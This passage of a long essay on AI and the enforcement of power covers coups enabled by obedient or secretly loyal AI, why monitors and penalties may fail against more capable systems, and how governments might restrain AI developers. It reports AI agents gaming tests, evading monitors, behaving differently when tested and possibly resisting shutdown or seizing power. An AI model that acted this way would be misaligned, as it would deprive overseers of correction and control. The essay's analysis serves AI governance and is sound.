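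Police blocked the gates, and many legislators climbed over the fence, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik. Crowds outside stood in the way of military vehicles. Special forces landed by helicopter and broke windows to get into the main building, where staff piled up furniture and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about one in the morning, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied about three and a half hours later.

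The soldiers had the weapons to stop the vote, and several officers later testified about why they hadn't stopped it. A colonel responsible for Seoul's restricted airspace held up clearance for the helicopters because nobody would tell him what they were for, which delayed them by about forty minutes. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, said Yoon phoned and ordered him to break down the door and drag the legislators out, and that he didn't carry out the order. Yoon denied giving the order. Another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, said he told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge.

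These officers had reasons to make themselves look good, and their troops did obey up to a point. The troops flew to the Assembly and forced their way in, and other soldiers occupied election commission offices. But when the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it also credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their duties half-heartedly.

The episode fits Weingast's model well. The rule about a majority vote was public and precise, so once the Assembly had voted, legislators, soldiers and crowds all knew that Yoon had no legal ground left. Yoon's arrest also fits the model. On 3 January 2025 his bodyguards kept investigators out of his residence for more than five hours. Police came back in far greater numbers on 15 January, and most of the bodyguards let them through. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

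An officer ordered to use force against the public's liberties may have minutes to decide whether the order is lawful, and the law may not give him a clear answer. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that would follow if a senior American commander defied an apparently lawful presidential order of this kind.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

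Yoon's order failed partly because it had to pass through many people. If an order must pass through five officers who decide independently and are each 80 percent likely to obey, it gets through about a third of the time. If five copies of the same AI system held those posts, they would probably all make the same decision, so the order would get through nearly 80 percent of the time, or every time if the system were built to obey.

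This is the central concern of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. It argues that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, and that sufficiently advanced AI would end that need. A leader could then seize power with very little human support and later discard the supporters he did have. The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. McMahon and Slantchev's simplifying assumption that one general decides what the whole army does would then become accurate.

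Forethought identifies three ways AI could raise the risk. The first is open loyalty to a leader. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and the developers might train them to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first. The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on until it reached systems the army bought. The third is that a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to hack the army's robots or build weapons in secret. Neither plan would require the army to have bought disloyal machines.

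The leader of such a coup wouldn't need to control every unit. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest from intervening. The leader also wouldn't need robots if officers relied on one AI system for advice. Someone who controlled that system could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded, which is the message Singh's plotters try to send from the radio station.

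The proposed safeguards try to keep several people or organisations in a position to say no:

- Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups or with planting hidden loyalties.
- No single person would direct enough military AI to seize power, and armies would buy their systems from several independent suppliers.
- Outside auditors would examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security measures would apply to senior executives too.
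- Developers would share information about their systems' abilities, and access to the systems themselves, with legislators and other independent bodies.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that he couldn't change some of them alone, such as the terms of a supply contract, and that removing others would alarm people who could still oppose him. It also expects that many potential usurpers would take an easy chance to seize power but wouldn't work for years to create one.

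The second reply repeats Weingast's argument. Cancelling an audit could warn the public in the same way as cancelling an election. But a warning only helps if the people who receive it can still withhold their cooperation, so the safeguards have to be in place before AI systems take over most of the army's and the government's work.

Uniform behaviour could also benefit the public, because a system that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse them at every post. Forethought wants military AI to refuse such orders even when a leader insists they are legal. It expects armies to resist this, since current systems follow instructions and leave legal judgment to human operators. Someone would also have to decide in advance what the machines should do when a president and a legislature each claim the law is on their side, as the king and Parliament did in 1642.

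## Why enforcement may fail against AI systems more capable than the enforcer

Police officers, competition regulators and constitutional judges must all meet roughly the same five requirements. They must notice a possible offence, judge whether it occurred, choose a penalty the offender would mind, impose it, and stay independent of him throughout. If they fail at any of these, the offender goes unpunished. If each requirement is met 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the enforcer punishes about 59 percent of offences. If each is met only 75 percent of the time, the figure falls to about 24 percent, which is too low to deter the offender in the policing example.

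An AI system could therefore escape punishment without beating its enforcer at everything. Either a moderate lead at every point or a very large lead at one might be enough.

### Noticing the act

People often hire an agent because it can do something they can't, which makes it hard for them to check its work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this old problem from law and economics to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. These systems can work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and they sometimes do things nobody would expect. Human monitoring is therefore a questionable safeguard for a system that is used because it outperforms people.

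A supervisor also needs to know what a system can do. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. These estimates can be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and safeguards that are adequate at the low end of that range may fail at the high end.

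There is also direct evidence that AI agents break rules on a small scale. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often agents pass a check without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 percent of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9 percent) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 percent). The rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time and Grok 78 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model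 ‘cheats’*.

Some of the most capable models cheated least, so greater ability doesn't always bring more cheating. But even a cheating rate of 0.8 percent means about eight dishonest acts in every thousand opportunities, and Gray Swan says agents meet such opportunities many times a day. Testers can also count only the cheating they recognise. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may accidentally teach models to evade their monitors, because that is the most efficient way to earn the reward. Kolt (2026) adds in *Superintelligence and Law* that models often detect when they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

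In experiments, overseers generally catch less as the system they oversee gains a larger capability lead over them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists the relative strength of agent and monitor among the factors that affected how accurately monitors detected a hidden second task.

However, an AI agent can be much easier to monitor than a person. Its developers can make it record everything it does, as Kolt notes, while an employer can't record all of an employee's thoughts and errands. People can also notice harm without understanding how it happened. A bank can tell that $10 million is missing without knowing how the thief got in. These advantages help as long as the agent can't alter the records and people discover the loss in time to respond.

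### Judging it

Even if the enforcer has a complete record of what the system did, someone still has to decide whether it broke a rule. Kolt cites a scenario in which the security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws, and telling it to make as much money as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, including some that humans couldn't understand and so wouldn't notice it using. Much of the law also assumes a human offender. Negligence depends on what a "reasonable person" would have done, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Billions of AI agents could each make harmless decisions that add up to a disaster without any of them breaking a law.

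Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes two reasons why a judge may be unable to assess a system's reasoning. The reasoning may be opaque, meaning that nobody can see it, or incomprehensible, meaning that people could see all of it and still not follow it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced opacity in 2016, when it let judges consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, at sentencing even though the developer kept its workings a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and judges could still make up their own minds. Better research tools or a change in trade-secret law could fix opacity, but neither would help with reasoning too difficult for any human judge to follow.

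But courts don't always need to know what an offender was thinking. They can hold a factory liable for poisoning a river whatever its managers intended. Laws in California and New York already refer to AI conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it. Kolt also concedes that the law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which have abilities no individual has, though he calls its record mixed.

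Judging a system by its results is also difficult, because people have to know what would have happened otherwise. Rost argues that a far more capable system could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess it. A system running a city's traffic might report fewer accidents because it made the roads safer or because it changed which collisions count.

### Choosing a penalty

Fines and prison work on people because people want money and freedom. Kolt argues that AI agents don't value either by default and may not care about their reputation. Developers could try to make agents care about these things, but this might backfire. An agent that wanted money for itself would have a conflict of interest with whoever it worked for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Penalties also don't help when an agent does harm through incompetence,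 which Kolt thinks is often the real problem.

This argument is weaker than it seems. An agent that seeks power because power is useful has the same reason to avoid losing it. Losing computing power would set back almost any goal it had, and the humans in Thompson's zinc game could impose that loss as a punishment. A company can't go to prison either, but it tries to avoid fines because they leave it with less to spend. A penalty could therefore, in principle, hurt the agents that most worry people.

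The threat of punishment may not deter some AI systems. If a thousand copies of a system share a goal, deleting the one that broke the law does little to set back that goal. An agent that will finish its task before the case reaches court has no reason to fear the verdict. An agent that expects its developers to replace it next month, whatever it does, may see little benefit in avoiding punishment.

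### Imposing it

The penalty also has to be credible. Kolt notes that switching off an agent may cause serious losses if people depend on it for something important. A hospital that runs on an AI system might lose more by shutting it down than by tolerating its misconduct. The Mexican government made a similar calculation under gunfire in Culiacán in 2019, but the hospital's dependence on the system could prevent a shutdown without any violence. The system might also resist, and in his later article Kolt warns that disabling or destroying agents more capable than people may become impossible in practice.

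It isn't obvious why a system would submit to a shutdown it could prevent. Rost considers several possibilities. Its makers may have given it the right values, its own reasoning may persuade it to keep people's trust, or its design may make escape impossible however clever it is, though nobody has shown how to design such a capable system that way. If none of these is true, it submits only because it isn't capable enough to resist.

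People strong enough to resist have sometimes stepped down anyway. The Romans made Cincinnatus dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He ended it in sixteen days and resigned at once. But he lived among people who expected him to resign and could have punished him for refusing.

People can shut down an AI system more intelligent than they are as long as they control the building, the power supply and every computer to which the system could have copied itself, because flipping a switch does not take great intelligence. Whether they have that control is a separate question from whether the system is more intelligent than they are.

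### Staying independent

Enforcers can't easily punish an offender they rely on. Kolt expects AI agents to be subject to the law, to use it through contracts and lawsuits, and increasingly to write and enforce it. Some of this has begun. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a water-meter law that ChatGPT had written. Some American federal judges use AI to research cases and draft opinions. Anthropic credits several Claude models with contributing to the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour.

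An AI agent that helps write the rules on cryptocurrency could make them lenient so that it can trade more freely. A less sinister danger is that legislators and judges will use systems built on the same underlying model. The judge's system is then likely to miss whatever the legislator's system missed.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. From August to October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because AI helped with the research. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The company said the details could speed up other developers. That may well be right, but without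 that evidence the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than METR would like.

Enforcement can still work when the enforcer relies on the regulated party. Judge Greene had AT&T draw up the plan for its own break-up, and the break-up went ahead. However, government lawyers and AT&T's competitors could read the plan and object to parts of it. An enforcer can likewise use an AI system's work and stay independent if someone else can check it.

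### Checks that fail together

Governments usually have several checks on power, so that one can catch what another misses. Rost argues that a large enough capability gap removes much of this protection. He considers an AI system that people have deliberately given authority over a limited matter, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. The law lets people overrule or dismiss the system, and Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He assesses it on six dimensions, using standards that already apply to bodies such as central banks.

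| Dimension | Question | Result when the system far exceeds its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others inspect, question and penalise it? | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
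| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the capability gap or the basic arrangement and would appear however people built the system. The subsidiarity failure, for example, could happen democratically. Legislators see that the system does its job well and give it another, and after enough sensible decisions of this kind they have little left to do. Non-domination is a demanding standard from the philosopher Philip Pettit. He thinks people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them,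 even if that person never uses it, so a kind and immensely capable AI ruler would still fail the standard.

Rost's most useful claim is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination stop being separate checks when overseers can't judge the performance of what they oversee. A central bank can be hard to understand and still answer to a legislature, because the legislature's own economists can tell whether inflation is on target, and the legislature can change the bank's mandate or replace its leaders. If overseers couldn't tell how well the bank was doing, they would lose the ability to question it, contest its decisions and penalise it for bad ones all at once.

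To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three checks each catch 90 percent of abuses when the overseers understand what the system is doing, but only 10 percent when they don't. If the overseers understand it nine times out of ten, about 7 percent of abuses get past all three checks, compared with 0.6 percent for three independent checks with the same average success rate. If they understand it only half the time, more than a third of abuses get through.

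Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition, since he calls a gap "radical" once it is wide enough to undermine these mechanisms. He does answer a related objection, that he judges a superhuman system by democratic standards it was bound to fail. He shows that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so the standards don't condemn everything. This reply is fair, but it doesn't show whether any real system will create a radical gap.

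His six dimensions also describe an AI that governs, while much of the worry about enforcement concerns an AI that breaks rules and, like a bank robber, doesn't need legitimacy. So we can't infer much from four failures out of six about how well enforcers would do, although they too could lose several safeguards at once if they stopped understanding the AI.

### Being cleverer and being in control

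Capability gaps are specific to particular abilities, so an AI system may be far better than its enforcer at planning and concealment but have no soldiers. It also needs electricity, chips and a building to house them. At present people control these things and governments hold most of the armed force, so superior planning does not by itself free the system from human control.

Intelligence can help an agent get resources it lacks. The agent could earn money, break into computers or persuade people to work for it. The East India Company, for example, beat the ruler of Bengal partly by conspiring with one of his commanders.

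The contest formula can include both considerations if a side's strength means its resources multiplied by how effectively it uses them. In the table below, an AI system faces everyone else, *m* is 2, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| AI's share of all resources | Chance of winning if 10 times as effective | Chance of winning if 100 times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
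| 10% | 55% | 99% |

An AI with no resources has no chance, however clever it is. With a hundredfold advantage in effectiveness, it needs only about 1 percent of the world's resources to have an even chance. Nobody knows how large this advantage could be, and it probably varies a great deal between situations. A clever program may have many ways to outwit a bank's security staff, but it can do little on a computer without power.

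Weaker parties can still combine, as they do under Hart's approximate equality, and the figures in the table apply when all of them do. If half of them stay out, an AI with 1 percent of resources and a hundredfold advantage wins about 80 percent of the time.

The gap may also be smaller than tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google figures on work inside those companies and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than benchmarks imply, because real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer. Seizing power from governments that are fighting back would be messier still. But task lengths in the OpenAI data are also growing, though more slowly than forecasters predicted, so Naam's argument is mainly a reason to expect more time.

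### One dominant AI or many

Carlsmith doubts that the first superintelligence is bound to have a decisive strategic advantage, but he finds such an advantage disturbingly plausible if AI progress is extremely fast. He thinks people may well be able to prevent it with help from other AI systems. Slightly weaker systems at the same company could have spent months strengthening the company's security and might still be watching the new system. Competing companies would have powerful systems of their own. It is unclear how much better one superintelligence would do than many fast, easily copied systems that are only somewhat more intelligent than people.

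These helpers could fail too. Carlsmith therefore describes a broader danger, a "global vulnerability condition", in which people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because efforts to restrict those systems succeed. He thinks this condition will be much harder to avoid than a single dominant AI.

In the earlier example, nine enforcers together hold a challenger of strength 4 to a 16 percent chance of winning. Suppose five of the nine are AI systems. If those five stop working for people, the challenger's chance rises to 50 percent, and if they join the challenger, it rises to 84 percent. Enforcement can therefore fail without any single AI system becoming stronger than every human institution, if the institutions depend on AI systems that stop cooperating.

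Those systems are less likely to stop all at once if different companies trained them in different ways. Carlsmith also lists checks that don't require trusting another powerful agent. Narrow programs could search code for hidden weaknesses, people could use tools whose behaviour they can verify, and defence may be easier than attack in some settings. He still expects the world to reach a global vulnerability condition if AI development continues on its present course.

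### Whether AI systems would try

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that anyone has shown that capable AI systems are likely to try to seize power, even if they could. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

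People who expect catastrophe often point to systems that learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such examples tend to involve simple systems with crude goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

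Thorstad also examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room where it will choose between two other outcomes. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it prefers the room two times out of three. Turner and colleagues generalised this reasoning to show that, in certain environments, most possible goals favour keeping options open and so avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that training doesn't pick goals at random. There are far more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her. An agent that avoids shutdown also doesn't necessarily want to rule the world.

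The objection to the mathematics is a good one. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model could give the expected answers. Many models that cheat in Gray Swan's tests could presumably also explain why cheating is wrong.

Even if Thorstad is right that dangerous power-seeking would be unusual, an authority has to cope with the unusual cases. If one advanced AI system in a thousand would seize power given a good opportunity, and developers independently train a thousand systems, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them would. Rarity is a real protection when no system is dominant, because the other 999 or so can help to stop the exception. It protects much less if the exception is the system with a decisive strategic advantage.

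## Limiting AI while governments are still stronger

Thorstad and his critics disagree about how many AI systems would seize power if they could. Governments don't have to settle that question yet, because they can still cut off electricity to any AI system they can find on their territory. If they expect to lose that ability, they have a reason to impose limits beforehand, much as regulators block mergers that would create a dominant firm.

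### Why a promise to stay obedient isn't enough

A government could instead let an AI developer become as powerful as it likes in return for a promise that it and its systems will go on obeying the law. Research on war explains why such a promise gives little assurance. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states that know each other's strength and motives ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger can promise to be moderate later, but nobody will be able to hold it to the promise, and once it is stronger it will want better terms. A declining rival that foresees this may attack early, even if it does not expect an invasion and fears only the peace it would have to accept later.

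Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power and what Russia would then do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but neither side could have relied on such a promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

The same reasoning applies to a government facing an AI developer, or an AI system, that is gaining on it. Suppose control over what the AI does from now on is worth 1, and the government has a 0.9 chance of winning a confrontation today but would lose 0.2 from the fight itself, whoever won. Acting now is then worth 0.7. Suppose also that if the government waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.4. If the two sides then avoid a fight by dividing control in proportion to their strength, the government gets 0.4, which is 0.3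 less than it would have expected from acting earlier.

The loss comes entirely from the change in strength. If the government's chance of winning stayed at 0.9, the same kind of settlement would give it 0.9, and it would have no reason to fight for 0.7.

The size of the loss depends on how the two sides bargain later. In the table, the AI's side would also lose 0.2 in a fight.

| Later settlement | Government's share | Loss from waiting |
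|---|---|---|
| The AI's side dictates terms | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shares match strength | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI's side gives up as much as it credibly can | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The last row uses Robert Powell's point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that nobody will believe a promise to accept less than one could get by fighting. The AI's side could get 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 by fighting, so it can't credibly offer the government more than 0.6, which is less than the 0.7 the government would get by acting now.

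The AI's side could give the government something today to make up the difference, but a year's income may not be enough. If the coming year counts for 5 percent of the total and the government receives everything the AI produces in it, the value of waiting rises only from 0.4 to 0.43. This is why Powell finds that bargains break down when shifts in power are both large and rapid. When the shift is slow, the rising side has many years to pay.

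A rising side can also limit its own growth. Fearon notes that it may gain from giving away some sources of its new strength, because this can save it from attack. An AI developer could train a smaller model, or let inspectors hold a switch that it can't override. If such limits kept the government's later chance of winning at 0.7, the government would lose nothing by waiting.

Powell gives a simple condition for fighting when both sides care a great deal about the future. Let *Δ* be the fall in the declining side's chance of winning, and let *d* be the fraction of the total that a fight would destroy. The declining side fights if

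*Δ* × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

If a fight would destroy 20 percent of the total, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy 40 percent, the fall must exceed 67 points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough.

A government can therefore become unwilling to enforce limits on AI long before it is too weak to do so. Suppose hospitals, banks and the army come to depend on AI, so that the harm from a confrontation rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Acting is then worth only 0.3 to the government, although it would still win nine times out of ten. It would do better to give way, which is worth 0.4.

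Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have challenged part of this theory. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, they argue that the threat of attack would deter a state from starting a military build-up if its rivals could fully observe it. On their account, preventive war requires uncertainty about whether power is shifting. If they are right, a government that can see what AI developers are doing may never have to use force against them. Without that information, it would have to either act on suspicion or wait.

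### What governments have and what they lack

Governments can act early against an AI developer without violence. Courts can issue orders against it, ministries can withhold contracts or refuse export licences, and officials could refuse to let a data centre connect to the power grid. If these measures failed, the police could enter the developer's premises.

Computer chips are probably the easiest part of AI to control. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips and the buyer, and most owners would need permission to move or resell them. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres,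 and disable itself if it entered a country where it wasn't authorised. Officials would check that chips declared obsolete were no longer in use.

Limits on chips work as long as powerful AI needs large numbers of them. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. But developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power, so a given limit on chips restricts them less over time.

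Governments are much weaker in knowledge. Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading companies understand the technology better than their regulators do, so a sudden advance or a hidden weakness could catch officials unprepared. American companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures measure different things, but they give some idea of where the experts work.

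Governments are also slow. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The main court case between the US government and an AI company has so far lasted more than twice that long.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That case began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

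According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

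Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The government had justified its actions in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. It had since backed away from the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic could access its models after delivery. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. National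 Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she cancelled the designation, made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about saboteurs, and that the majority's reading would let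 the government threaten any contractor whose terms it disliked.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws differ, but the judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin found that the government was retaliating against criticism, while the appeals court thought it was reacting to a failed negotiation. Lin described Anthropic's restrictions on military use as purely contractual, since the company can't enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon uses the model. Katsas thought the company could enforce them through training.

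On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

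The state was plainly the stronger side in that Anthropic could resist it only by suing, and the company offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But the punishment doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much. The appeals court noted reports that the company's value had since risen above $900 billion. Segal observes that the armed forces were using Claude in operations in Iran when the Pentagon designated the company a risk, and Lin found that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers. A defence secretary would find it harder to make such a threat if one company were far ahead of the rest.

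The government was also using its strength to remove limits on an AI system. Officials argued that a private company shouldn't have a say in the chain of command, a reasonable worry for anyone who fears that companies will grow stronger than states. Someone more afraid of a leader using obedient AI to stage a coup would want systems that refuse some orders. Either way, a government that can impose limits on AI won't necessarily want to.

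### An accord, an audit and a proposed law

The Trump administration has sought some limits by agreement. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. (According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will choose their own auditors, and they will do so before they know exactly what the auditors have to check, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027.

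METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, suggests what outsiders can achieve with good access. METR measured how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, and said it had not yet observed that much acceleration from current ones.

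Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and Anthropic decided which evidence to remove from the published report. A law could give evaluators a right of access and have a public official decide what stays secret. Anthropic's rivals still wouldn't see the sensitive details, but the company would no longer make the final decision on what the public could read about it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation requiring the leading developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block a training run that it judged too dangerous. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

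The waiting period is most relevant to Powell's problem, because it would slow the shift in strength and give officials time to learn what the new model can do. The power to block training matters because an evaluator who finds a danger would otherwise have to rely on the developer to act.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Big companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect them from competition. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which looks suspicious. But the rules are for the leading developers, and a compulsory wait hurts the leading company most. The risk of capture is a good reason to read a bill closely and to keep the companies from choosing the evaluators, but a weak reason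 to leave training unregulated.

Anthropic has also imposed limits on itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 8 to 12 hours for each week of delay. The delay applies only to Anthropic, and its smaller-scale research is continuing. A rule that covered both research and training at every developer could postpone those capabilities by much longer, but somebody would have to enforce it.

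### Could a company outgrow the state?

An essay on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence argues that the leading AI company might become stronger than any government. As AI gets better at hacking, fraud and perhaps assassination, people will need AI to protect themselves, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. The top companies are now within a few months of one another. But if AI takes over AI research and speeds it up, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. At ten times the usual pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. The police and the army might then have to buy all their protection from the company that most threatened them. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and build weapons with them, as Forethought warned.

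This argument can understate governments' ability to resist. A company that hoped to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would, in effect, need power over every government on Earth. At least one government's police can reach the company's buildings and staff, and governments usually resist when someone prepares to overrule them. Companies also depend on courts to protect their property, as AT&T did.

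Much of the disagreement is about speed. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* compares how fast an actor gains power with how fast others can notice the threat and combine against it. Napoleon, Hitler and imperial Japan all did well until their expansion slowed, which gave their enemies time to form coalitions, including the unlikely one between the United States and the Soviet Union. On this view, a company that needed ten years to reach superintelligence would probably face such a coalition, but one that needed only months might not. A reader who replied to the essay added that copies of one AI could work together better than people or rival companies' systems can. Unlike most large organisations, a company made up largely of such copies might not become slow and clumsy as it grew.

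Segal thinks it is still an open question in the United States whether companies or the state should govern AI. He considers the technology companies comparable in power to countries in some respects, since they can set technical standards before regulators do and could cut weaker states off from their models. In China, he sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in command. The answer may therefore differ by country, and a government too small to host any of the leading companies could lose control of them first.

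The evidence so far suggests that governments are still stronger than AI companies. Anthropic, one of the strongest AI companies in the world, responded to threats from the American government by hiring lawyers. We can infer little from this about what would happen after a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but it does mean that the American government still has time to set terms.

The Planned Obsolescence essay suggests two such terms. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody could keep the best systems to themselves. They would also have to train their models to obey the law over the company, with safeguards against the secret loyalties that Forethought describes. An independent party would need to verify both. The first rule could conflict with other safety measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters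 against misuse, and a duty to sell would force it to choose between releasing such a model before the filters are ready and not using it at all.

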